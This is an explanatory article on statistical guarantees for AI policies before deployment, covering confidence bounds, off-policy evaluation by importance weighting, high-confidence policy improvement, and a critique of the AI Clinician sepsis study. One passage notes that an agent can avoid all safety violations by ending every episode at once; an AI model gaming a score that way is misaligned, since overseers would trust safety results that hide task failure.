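# Formal performance guarantees for AI policies before deployment

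## What a performance guarantee says and what it assumes

A performance guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical statement, proved before deployment, about how well the system will perform in use. A typical guarantee is that the expected success rate is at least 88%, with 99% confidence. Guarantees usually include a confidence level because they are based on a finite batch of trials or records, and another batch would have given slightly different results. Researchers have worked on guarantees for advertising systems, hospital treatment rules, drones, robot arms and aircraft controllers, and some now want them for general-purpose language models.

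The object being tested is a policy, which is a learned or programmed rule that chooses an action based on what the system observes. For example, a policy might turn a robot arm's camera images into movements, or a patient's chart into a dose. Each run of the policy receives a score, which may be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or a quantity such as revenue. Situations vary from run to run, and the environment distribution describes how likely each one is. Expected performance is the policy's average score over all the situations it will encounter, weighted by those probabilities.

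A tester has to infer a policy's expected performance from its average performance over a finite number of runs, n, because observing expected performance directly would take infinitely many.

### The standard form

Most statistical guarantees have this form:

*With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data, expected performance is at least L.*

L is the lower confidence bound, which the tester computes from the data. The confidence level is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses the same form for classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two classes), but with an upper bound on an error rate instead of a lower bound on a score.

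Expected performance is fixed but unknown, whereas L is random because another hundred trials would have produced a different L. So 95% confidence means that a tester who repeats the procedure many times will get a true bound at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that this particular policy has a 95% chance of being good. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, checked how often such bounds held on five simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task they computed 100 separate 95% bounds on the success rate, each from 40 runs, and compared them with the success rate over 1,000 further runs. Depending on the task, between 90 and 97 of the 100 bounds held, roughly as expected given that the reference rates were themselves estimates.

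### Averages, failure rates and proofs

People often run together three claims that support quite different decisions.

A bound on the average score over many runs still allows many of those runs to go badly. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the true average is 0.9, a fifth of runs could score 0.5, or a tenth could score 0, with the rest scoring 1.

A bound on how often a policy's runs fail requires a definition of failure. If each run scores either 1 or 0, this bound is equivalent to a bound on expected performance, because expected performance is then the success rate. With graded scores, the two bounds are no longer equivalent. Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores. For every score level, they take the observed share of runs at or below that level and add a fixed margin. Under a standard formula, the margin is about 0.12 for 100 runs and 95% confidence, and theirs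 is slightly smaller. A buyer can choose any score as the cutoff for bad performance and read off a bound on how often the policy will score at or below it.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a vendor delivers as sealed software. The paper describes its lower bound on reward as the minimum reward the agent would receive, but its formula bounds only the mean, and the reward in any single episode can fall below it.

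Another kind of guarantee is a proof that covers every case in a model. It might show that no sequence of positions the model allows can end in a collision, and it needs no δ. But it does need a mathematical description of the surroundings and, usually, a policy simple enough to analyse. Vincent and colleagues do not use such methods for their camera-driven robot arms because they assume neither such a description nor a simple policy. The proof covers only what is in the model, so if the model leaves out wind, the proof does not cover windy days.

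### A worked example: 95 successes in 100 trials

If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 independent trials, how low could its true success rate be, at a confidence level of 95% (δ = 0.05)?

One answer comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For n independent scores that all lie between a and b, the chance that the observed average exceeds the true average by ε or more is at most

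exp(−2nε² / (b − a)²).

Set this equal to δ and solve for ε. That gives the margin to subtract from the observed average:

ε = (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here b − a = 1, n = 100 and ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so ε = √(3.00/200) ≈ 0.122. The lower bound is L = 0.95 − 0.122 ≈ 0.83.

The exact binomial method, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial formula to calculate the chance of seeing 95 or more successes in 100 trials for any candidate success rate p. It rules out every p for which that chance is below 5% and reports the smallest remaining p as the lower bound L. For example, it rules out 0.85, where the chance is about 0.16%, but keeps 0.90, where it is about 5.8%. The bound is L ≈ 0.898. Software finds L as the 5% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters 95 and 6. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for qualifying AI agents for use in businesses,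 uses the same formula.

Hoeffding's bound is seven points below the exact one, for the same data and confidence level, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores. It therefore has to hold for the most scattered scores in that range, which are successes and failures in equal numbers. The average of 100 such scores has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with only about 0.022 for a policy that succeeds 95% of the time. The exact method accounts for this smaller spread, so its bound is tighter. Langford notes that this advantage grows as the error rate approaches zero. The methods differ much less in his own example, a classifier with 38 errors in 100, where Hoeffding's formula puts the true error rate between 0.26 and 0.50 and the exact method puts it between 0.30 and 0.47.

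Hoeffding's inequality is still useful because it works for any bounded score, while the exact method works only for success and failure. But when scores can span a wide range, its lower bound can fall far below the measured mean. In one of the simulated tasks in *CORE-RL*, a policy earned a mean reward of about 26 over 10,000 episodes, but the lower bound was about −274. Solving the formula for the range gives about 20,000, so *CORE-RL* must have allowed rewards to vary that widely, and the bound is so low almost entirely for that reason.

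A textbook shortcut treats the observed average as if it followed a bell curve. For 95 successes in 100 trials, it gives a lower bound of 0.914, which is higher than the exact bound and so dangerously overstates the performance that can be guaranteed. For 100 successes in 100, the observed scatter is zero, so the formula puts the true success rate at exactly 100%. Langford calls the practice misleading for this reason.

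### When nothing has failed yet

The case of zero failures deserves its own formula, because it is the result every developer hopes for. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to δ and solve:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so if a policy completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n. A hundred such trials bound the failure rate at about 3%, and bounding it at one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

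*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Keyhole surgery was booming, and some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series. By this rule, a complication that has not happened in 60 operations may still happen in one out of 20.

Hoeffding's formula would need more than 1,600 failure-free trials to reach the 3% bound that the exact method reaches with 100. Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the exact method's in proportion to 1/n, so the gap in required trials grows as the bound gets tighter.

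Even a few failures sharply increase the number of trials needed. GS and colleagues tabulate how many trials it takes to show a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. With no failures, 45 trials are enough. With one failure it takes 77, with ten it takes 306, and with a hundred it takes 2,275, where the observed failure rate is 4.4%. It takes more trials to tell whether a policy meets the limit when its failure rate is close to it.

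### The assumptions

The bounds above are theorems, so when one misleads beyond its stated δ, the fault lies in an assumption. There are five to check.

- The test cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), which means that the tester draws each case separately from the same distribution. A team that keeps running trials until the results look good breaks this assumption.
- The policy meets the same distribution in use as in testing. A robot that Vincent and colleagues tested at pouring ice from a red cup succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with no other red object in view, and in 4 of 50 with one.
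- The score is bounded and measures the right thing. In *CORE-RL*, a simulated car-like robot reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes and overran its safety limit in 19.5% of them.
- The policy does not change. A vendor who updates the model behind a remote interface a week after the test has put a new policy under an old certificate.
- Nobody chose the policy on the data that certify it. Give 20 policies 100 trials each, all with a true success rate of exactly 90%, and there is a 38% chance that at least one of them shows an L above 0.90.

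The last failure can be avoided by freezing the policy before collecting fresh test data. Langford describes the test as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before seeing any test examples, and *READY or Not* likewise freezes its settings before the final evaluation. A written test plan addresses much of the first failure. Vincent and colleagues advise choosing the number of trials and the method for selecting starting conditions before running the robot. They also warn about gradual changes between trials, such as fading light at sunset.

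The second assumption is harder to justify. Langford says his only unverifiable assumption is that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which in his setting includes future examples as well as test ones. He gives the example of rain prediction, where neighbouring days resemble each other and only well-separated days are nearly independent. No amount of test data can establish that next year will resemble the test. A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations tested and those met in use, can make L wrong by any amount, unless the tester has lowered L in advance to allow for a stated amount of shift.

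A score can miss failures without any obvious sign. GS and colleagues note that an agent can avoid all safety violations by ending every episode immediately. One of their policies broke its safety limit in 3.7% of episodes, which would have passed a 5% limit on safety failures alone. It also failed at its task in 10% of episodes, which brought the total failure rate to 13.7%, far from acceptable.

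### From a bound to a decision

A deployment rule specifies in advance which evidence permits use and what happens if that evidence is missing. The simplest rule is to deploy the new policy if L exceeds the baseline, which is the performance of whatever the policy would replace, and otherwise to keep the present system or gather more data.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies a slightly different form of the rule, adopting the new policy only if a lower bound on its improvement over the old policy is above zero. This form is safer when the old policy's performance is also an estimate, because the bound accounts for the uncertainty in both.

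The rule can accept a policy that is worse than the baseline or reject one that is better. *Policy Learning with Abstention* tracks both errors in its experiments, using a mistake rate and an improvement rate. The confidence level controls only the first error. If the assumptions hold, the chance of adopting a policy no better than the baseline is at most δ, however few trials there are. Avoiding the second error depends on having enough data.

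Suppose the baseline succeeds 90% of the time, and the tester uses the exact method at 95% confidence. The policy with 95 successes in 100 has L = 0.898, so it just misses. With 96 successes it would have passed. Now take a policy whose true success rate is 95%, clearly better than the baseline. It gets 96 or more successes in 100 trials only about 44% of the time, so the rule turns it away more often than not. With 1,000 trials it would pass almost every time. The observed success rate is the same in every row below:

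| Successes | L by Hoeffding | L by the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 0.676 | 0.784 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.828 | 0.898 |
| 950 of 1,000 | 0.911 | 0.937 |

A low value of the lower bound L is not evidence that a policy is bad. Vincent and colleagues make the same point about their own bounds, which can show that a policy meets a threshold but not that it misses one. Their ice-pouring robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gives a 95% lower bound of 0.641 on its success rate. That is enough for a user who needs 60%, but 50 trials were too few to tell whether the robot meets a 70% requirement. Showing that a policy falls short requires an upper bound on its performance.

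A policy can also be rejected because the test is strict. GS and colleagues rejected one policy that failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%, above the 5% limit. They had tightened the confidence level so that their statements about nine different noise conditions would all hold at once. Without that adjustment, the same formula gives a bound of about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. Both bounds are valid, but the lower one applies only when a single noise condition is considered on its own.

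What to do after a failed test depends on why it failed. For policies learned from recorded data, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three possible needs: more data, a better family of candidate policies or models, or a different training procedure. More data is the natural first thing to try when L is low but the observed average is well above the baseline. If the observed average is below the baseline, more trials will probably only confirm that the policy falls short.

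The formulas above assume that the tester computes the bound only once. A tester who sees it fall short, runs more trials and computes it again has two chances to pass by luck. This problem affects the suggestion from GS and colleagues to save effort by adding episodes only when early results leave certification within reach. If the plan provides for two looks from the start, the tester can use δ = 0.025 at each to keep the total chance of error within 5%. For trials with no fixed end, Vincent and colleagues point to confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the tester looks.

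## An advertising policy judged from another policy's records

The bounds in the previous section come from running the new policy, but a company may want a guarantee before it runs the policy. A large website already has a policy that chooses which advertisement each visitor sees, and records of those choices and the clicks that followed. When its engineers propose a new policy, they want to know how many clicks it will get, but the records show only how visitors responded to the advertisements that the old policy picked.

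Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's performance from data that a different policy, the behaviour policy, produced. Earlier methods for sequences of decisions gave estimates without confidence bounds. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh added a lower confidence bound and tried it on an advertising problem from Adobe, where all three did research.

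### Reweighting the records

In an example with a single decision, the old policy shows advertisement A or B with equal probability. Visitors click on A 10% of the time and on B 2% of the time. The new policy would show A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Since A makes up half of the old policy's records but would make up nine-tenths of the new policy's, each record of A should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and each record of B 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The reweighted click rate is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.092, which equals the new policy's click rate, 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02.

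The same idea works for a sequence of decisions. A trajectory τ records what the policy observed at each step of a run (s₁, s₂, …), the action it took (a₁, a₂, …) and the reward that followed. The return R(τ) is the total reward, and the horizon T is the number of steps. After observing s, the behaviour policy takes action a with probability b(a | s), and the new policy takes it with probability π(a | s).

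The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor. Some come from the policy's choices, and the rest come from the environment, such as the chance that this visitor clicks on this advertisement. Nobody knows the environment's factors, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio

w(τ) = Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | b) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ).

This ratio, w(τ), is the importance weight, and X = R(τ) · w(τ) is the importance-weighted return. Computing the weight requires the behaviour policy's probability for every recorded action. Advertising software can log these probabilities, but hospital records lack them and may also omit the reasons for a doctor's decision. The next section covers this problem.

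The average of X over many records is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected performance. To see why, average X over the trajectories that the behaviour policy produces:

E[X] = Σ Pr(τ | b) · R(τ) · Pr(τ | π) / Pr(τ | b) = Σ Pr(τ | π) · R(τ).

The last sum is the new policy's expected return.

This argument has a gap if the new policy sometimes shows an advertisement that the old one never showed. Trajectories containing that advertisement cannot occur in the records, so the first sum leaves them out. Thomas and colleagues deal with this by rescaling returns so that the worst possible return is 0 and the best is 1. Leaving out a trajectory then has the same effect as giving it the worst possible return, which can only lower E[X], so a lower bound on E[X] is still a lower bound on the new policy's performance. This would fail with negative returns, because leaving out a trajectory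 with a negative return would raise the estimate.

### Why long sequences are hard

Suppose the old policy chooses between two advertisements with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy chooses one of them with probability 0.9 each time. A record in which the old policy chose that advertisement at all 20 steps has a weight of 1.8²⁰, or about 127,000. Such a record occurs about once in a million runs of the old policy, but in 12% of runs of the new one. A record with ten choices of each advertisement has a weight of about 0.00004. A few records can therefore determine the whole estimate, and the most important ones may be missing.

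The average weight is 1, but its variance is 1.64²⁰ − 1, or about 19,800. Even if every return were exactly 1, reducing the estimate's standard error to 0.1 would take about two million records. With 40 steps instead of 20, it would take about 39 billion.

Evaluating the new policy takes many more records when it differs greatly from the old one than when it differs slightly. If the new policy chose the preferred advertisement with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, the variance over 20 steps would be only 0.22, and 22 records would give the same standard error.

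Large weights also make Hoeffding's bound too loose to be useful, because its margin grows in proportion to the range of the scores. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They generated 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps from a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a better one. The average importance-weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, although the quantity being estimated cannot be below 0.

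### Capping the large values

To derive their bound (Theorem 1), Thomas and colleagues first replace each weighted return X with Y = min(X, c), where c is a fixed cap. Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. The missing advertisements could also only lower the mean, so they did not invalidate the lower bound either.

The capped values lie between 0 and c, and the next step applies an inequality that Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, the empirical Bernstein bound. Unlike Hoeffding's, it takes account of how scattered the data actually are. With one cap for all n records, sample mean Ȳ and sample standard deviation s, the result is

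L = Ȳ − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The middle term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and depends on the observed scatter. The cap appears directly only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the mountain-car problem, a cap of 100 makes the last term about 0.009. Without a cap, c would have to be the largest possible value, and the term would be about 130,000.

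A high cap c inflates the last term, while a low one cuts away real performance and lowers Ȳ. The best value in the mountain-car problem was around 100. But the theorem requires c to be fixed in advance, because someone who tried many caps on the same records and kept the highest bound would be choosing the luckiest one. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one-twentieth of the records, use them to predict which cap will give the highest bound, and compute L from the rest. They call this method ad hoc. A poor choice of cap loosens the bound but leaves it valid.

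The four methods they compared gave these 95% lower bounds for the same 100,000 trajectories:

| Method | What sets the margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | Observed scatter and largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Whole observed distribution | 0.055 |
| Theorem 1 | Observed scatter and the cap | 0.154 |

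Anderson's 1969 bound is the most similar to the new one because it uses the largest observed value instead of the largest possible value. However, it requires identically distributed data, so it cannot be applied to records pooled from several behaviour policies. Companies that have changed their policy over the years have data of this kind. Theorem 1 applies to such records because it allows a different cap for each one and requires only that they be independent.

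### The advertising test

The advertising test ran in a simulator. Thomas and colleagues used an Adobe tool to fit a model of visitor behaviour to data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The model describes each visitor by 31 numbers. At each of 20 steps, the policy picks one of two classes of advertisement, the visitor clicks or does not, and the 31 numbers change. The score is the number of clicks. Most trajectories contain no clicks, so they provide little evidence about which class of advertisement works better.

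The behaviour policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory, or 0.38% per step. The new policy, from an in-house learning algorithm, earned about 0.086 clicks per trajectory, roughly 12% more. Thomas and colleagues knew both figures because they could run each policy for a million simulated trajectories, but a company with a live website would know only the behaviour policy's figure.

Theorem 1 gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 from 2 million trajectories of the behaviour policy, while Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The simplest deployment rule would accept the new policy, since 0.077 exceeds the baseline of 0.0765. But the guaranteed gain is only about 0.7%, and Thomas and colleagues thought it might not justify the high overhead costs of deploying a new policy. They collected another 3 million trajectories from the behaviour policy, which risked nothing, and the bound rose to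 0.0803, a guaranteed gain of about 5%.

They then ran the new policy in the simulator, added a million of its trajectories to the data, and recomputed the bound. The published bound is 0.81, almost ten times the policy's true average, so it is presumably a misprint for 0.081.

The first gain is even weaker evidence than it looks because the baseline is also an estimate. If clicks are rare and roughly independent, estimating 0.0765 from 2 million trajectories leaves a 95% margin of about 0.0003, more than half of the guaranteed gain of 0.0005. A company that planned to check the results at both 2 million and 5 million trajectories would also have to split δ between the two checks. It should compare L with the baseline plus the smallest gain that would cover the cost of switching. Writing down that threshold beforehand would settle in advance whether 0.077 is good enough.

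### From a bound to a rule for proposing policies

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh built the bound into an algorithm that searches for a new policy instead of only evaluating a given one. The user picks a required level of performance, normally the baseline's, and an error probability δ. The algorithm is safe, in the paper's sense, if the probability that it proposes a policy below the required level is at most δ.

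A search that tested thousands of policies on the same records would almost certainly find one that passed by luck, the problem that the previous section met with 20 policies. The algorithm therefore works as follows:

1. It puts one-fifth of the trajectories into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. It searches for a single candidate policy using only the training set.
3. It computes the candidate's lower bound from the test set, once.
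4. If the bound reaches the required level, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

Step 2 can use any search method, because the guarantee comes entirely from step 3. But a poor search may choose a candidate that fails the test, so the algorithm picks the candidate with the best estimated performance among those it predicts will pass. The candidate with the best estimate overall might differ so much from the old policy that its weights would be very large and its bound too loose to pass.

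When data are scarce, the search tends to find policies that look good on the training set and then fail the test. One remedy is to blend each candidate with the old policy. With an equal blend, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 must have a new probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This also limits the importance weights, since the ratio for that action can be at most 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, against 2.5 without blending. In the mountain-car problem, the plain version produced a guaranteed improvement from 900 trajectories, and a version that used the data to choose the amount of blending needed only 400.

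The algorithm can also run repeatedly, with each accepted policy producing the records for the next round. Thomas and colleagues named this version Daedalus. Its guarantee applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of rounds. The variant they used in their experiments also keeps old test data for later tests. Strictly speaking, this breaks the guarantee after the first change of policy, because results from those data have already influenced which candidates come up later. They accepted the flaw because they expected it to matter far less than the bound's conservatism. The observed error rates support that expectation. They were zero in a small grid world and in an advertising simulator, and under 0.6% in mountain car, where the limit was 5%.

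The guarantees assume that the future resembles the records. Thomas and colleagues say that they are only approximate otherwise, and mention that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because visitors' behaviour changes. Thomas later extended the design to other limits a user might set, under the name Seldonian algorithms.

### Cheaper intervals and what no method can avoid

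An error rate far below the permitted 5% means the bound requires more data than necessary. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares the bound with two approximate alternatives. The first, a t-test, is a version of the bell-curve shortcut from the previous section. The second, a bootstrap, draws thousands of new samples from the existing records, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages to estimate how uncertain the original average is.

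Thomas and colleagues tested how often each bound is wrong by drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a known distribution with a long upper tail and computing 95% lower bounds 100,000 times. The capped bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes. In the policy-search experiments, the bootstrap version needed the least data and could find improvements from as few as 50 trajectories.

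That is a large saving, but neither method has a finite-sample guarantee. The bell-curve shortcut overstated performance in the earlier example of 95 successes in 100 trials. Here it understates performance because the rare values are unusually high instead of unusually low. Nothing ensures that the rare values in the next problem will also be high. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on these intervals "semi-safe". They also point out that the extra assumption may be a minor worry if the environment is changing anyway.

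Another option is to fit a model of the environment to the records and run the new policy in it, which avoids multiplying 20 ratios together. Refitting the model on resampled records and rerunning the policy each time gives an interval. Adobe's simulator is such a model, and running the new policy in it gave the figure of 0.086 directly. But if the model is wrong about how visitors respond, the interval will centre on the wrong value, and more data will narrow the interval without correcting the error.

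Part of the need for data is unavoidable with any method. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of T steps, while the new one always follows one particular sequence of actions. Suppose also that two environments differ only in the reward for that sequence, which is the full reward in the first and nothing in the second. The records can distinguish the environments only if at least one record contains the sequence, and each has a 1 in 2ᵀ chance of containing it. A valid method may approve the new policy in the second environment at most 5% of the time. To approve it half the time in the first, the method needs at least a 45% chance that the sequence appears in the records. That takes about 630,000 records for 20 steps and about 660 billion for 40.

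The argument allows the reward to depend on the entire sequence of actions. If the current observation contains everything relevant about the past, a method can combine the first half of one trajectory with the second half of another, and the amount of data need not double with each extra step. But that is a further assumption about the environment, and the records may not be enough to confirm it. The bound of Thomas and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, but it requires more trajectories as a result.

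### Two uses from 2026

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas, small steps and a bound against a baseline, to buses that follow a fixed route but may detour to pick up passengers on request. At certain stops the policy decides whether to detour, and its score is the number of passengers served.

Searching for a policy with a high lower bound is slow because every candidate requires a new computation over all the records. Capping also makes the search harder. Once a trajectory's weighted return reaches the cap, small changes to the policy no longer affect it, so it doesn't show which changes would help. *Hi-CoLA* addresses both problems by training a neural network to predict the bound. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the current policy, discards those that differ too much from it, computes the 2015 bound at 90% confidence for the rest, and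 trains the network on the results. It then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, stopping when the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the records.

In a simulated service with five fixed and four flexible stops, the starting policy served an average of 57.1 passengers an hour in its worst 5% of hours. *Hi-CoLA* raised this to 63.5, compared with 62.0 for the best competing method and only 57.5 for Daedalus. When the starting policy made its detours at random, *Hi-CoLA* still reached 63.4. Kang and colleagues also simulated a real bus route through a medical district in Chicago, where performance rose steadily over training. The starting policy there kept to the fixed route 99% of the time, so a new policy that detoured half the time would have a ratio of 50 at each detour.

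Kang and colleagues describe the resulting policy as certified, but the 90% does not apply to it. The network only predicts a bound, and a search for the highest prediction will favour policies whose bounds the network overestimates. The search also uses the same records for every candidate. The final step of *High Confidence Policy Improvement* addresses this by testing the finished policy once on records not used in the search, but Kang and colleagues describe no such test. They do show that performance improved in simulation.

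Shops that decide how much stock to order can often avoid importance weights. Customers want the same amount however much the shop ordered, so the shop can use past demand to calculate what any ordering rule would have cost. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to test rules that a language model writes as short, readable programs. It runs each new rule on past demand alongside a reference rule that the shop trusts. The system may deploy the new rule only if the lower bound on its saving over the reference rule is at least ξ, an allowance for the difference between past and future demand. If no new rule passes, the shop keeps the reference rule.

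The language model writes each rule after seeing how the earlier ones did, so here too there are many chances for a rule to look good by luck. Huang and colleagues test many candidates and divide δ among them, whereas Thomas and colleagues tested one candidate once. With six starting rules and 60 rounds of search, there are at most 125 comparisons. At δ = 0.05, covering all of them makes Hoeffding's margin only about 1.5 times as wide as for a single comparison. But dividing δ is not enough if rules that adapt to earlier results are tested on the same data. The proof then also requires fresh data for each comparison or another correction for the reuse.

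The safety guarantee assumes that all these margins hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and that average future savings differ from average past savings by at most ξ. A third assumption, about the language model, affects only whether the search succeeds. If each round has a probability of at least q of producing a rule good enough to pass, the chance of finding a genuine improvement within J rounds is at least 1 − δ − (1 − q)ᴶ. With q = 0.05, J = 60 and δ = 0.05, that is about 90%.

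In tests on 30 synthetic demand histories, *InvEvolve* beat the best of five classical ordering rules in 25 cases. On 30 histories from real shops, it did so in 20 cases, compared with 16 for a deep-learning method. In those 20 cases, its costs were 9.2% lower on average. Losing to the best of the five rules in the other ten does not in itself break the guarantee, which is only that *InvEvolve* will do no worse than the chosen reference rule.

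The experiments, however, did not meet the proof's conditions. Nobody can observe the gap between past and future demand in advance, so Huang and colleagues estimated ξ from how much earlier savings had differed from later ones. For short histories, they replaced Hoeffding's margin with a narrower one based on the t-test, which they describe as a screening heuristic and not a valid substitute for the formal certificate. The shop data also recorded sales rather than demand, and sales fall short of demand when a product runs out. The researchers used unusually low sales to guess when products had run out, then filled in the missing demand with a statistical model.

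## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

Anyone who wants to judge a learned treatment policy before trying it on patients must rely on hospital records alone. These records list what doctors did and how patients fared, but they often omit the reasons for a decision. This gap is more serious than the one in the shop records above, because a doctor's reasons may also affect how the patient fares.

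The best-known case concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors in intensive care support the blood pressure of septic patients with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can cause harm, and doctors disagree about how much of each treatment to give and when. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a policy that recommends doses of both.

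### The AI Clinician

The researchers used two American databases. MIMIC-III, from a teaching hospital in Boston, supplied 17,083 admissions for building the policy. A much larger database from the company Philips supplied 79,073 admissions for testing it. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and defined the problem as follows:

- The state summarises 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorts the summaries into 750 groups of similar cases, and the policy receives only the group.
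- The action is one of 25 dose combinations, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
- The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, reduced by 1% for every step before it arrives.

The researchers modeled the illness by counting how often patients moved from one group to another after each action. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to stay close to known practice. A standard algorithm then found the action with the highest expected reward for each group.

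Sorting the records differently leads to a different policy, so the researchers built 500 models, each from a random 80% of the Boston patients. They scored each model's policy on the other 20%, using a version of the reweighting in the previous section, and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound. That bound exceeded a 95% upper bound on the value of the clinicians' decisions.

In the Philips database, the median estimate was 84.5 for the chosen policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's treatments were on average reliably more valuable than the clinicians', but said it would need clinical trials.

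The size of the estimated benefit is a reason for doubt. Ignoring the 1% reductions, a value V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, so 84.5 means that about 8% of patients would die, and allowing for the reductions lowers that rate further. The hospital death rate in the Philips data was 16.4%. Halving the death rate by adjusting the doses of two old treatments would be extraordinary, given that, as the researchers themselves noted, every attempt in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop a new treatment that reduces sepsis deaths had failed.

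### How firm was the lower bound?

The estimate behind the bound was a weighted average, Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where Rᵢ is a patient's return and wᵢ the importance weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients keeps the estimate between the worst and best returns in the data, but it also introduces bias. If only one patient has a nonzero weight, the estimate is that patient's return.

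The confidence bounds came from a bootstrap, which has no finite-sample guarantee. The researchers acknowledged that both the estimate and the interval might be biased, but considered the approach safe enough for healthcare. Choosing the policy with the highest of 500 bounds on the same patients also favours policies that scored well by chance. The Philips data help with that problem because the researchers did not use them to choose the policy.

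A larger difficulty is that the weights require the probability that a doctor would choose each dose. The researchers had to estimate these probabilities from the doses that patients in the same group received, so the estimates depend on how the program forms the groups. To test this, they kept the chosen policy fixed and estimated the probabilities from 500 different groupings. The policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound with 66.4% of the groupings, but the claimed advantage was not established with the other third.

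The recommendations are also sensitive to the grouping. Shortly before the AI Clinician paper appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) studied a similar sepsis policy on the same Boston database in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Three of them also worked on the AI Clinician paper. Rerunning the clustering from a different random start produced policies that agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices with 100 groups, and 14% with 200 groups.

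### Few patients received the recommended treatment

If a policy recommends a single action in each state, its evaluation gives zero weight to any patient whose doctor departed from it even once. Of the 3,855 test patients in a study by Gottesman and colleagues, only 25 on average had any weight. Those 25 had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

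The AI Clinician's evaluation avoided zero weights by treating the policy as if it took the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. If the 24 other actions share that 1% equally, each departure still reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. Counting patients with non-zero weight is then no longer informative. A common alternative is

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

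For 100 patients with equal weights, this gives 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it gives about 4.

The matching patients may also be healthier than the rest. One of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tested ranked a policy of never giving either treatment above all the others. The only records consistent with that policy come from patients who were well enough to need neither. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out a similar result in the AI Clinician's published results in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. They argued that the AI policy's score is inflated too. If the policy disagrees with doctors about the hardest cases, deaths among those patients count against the doctors but barely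 affect the policy's score.

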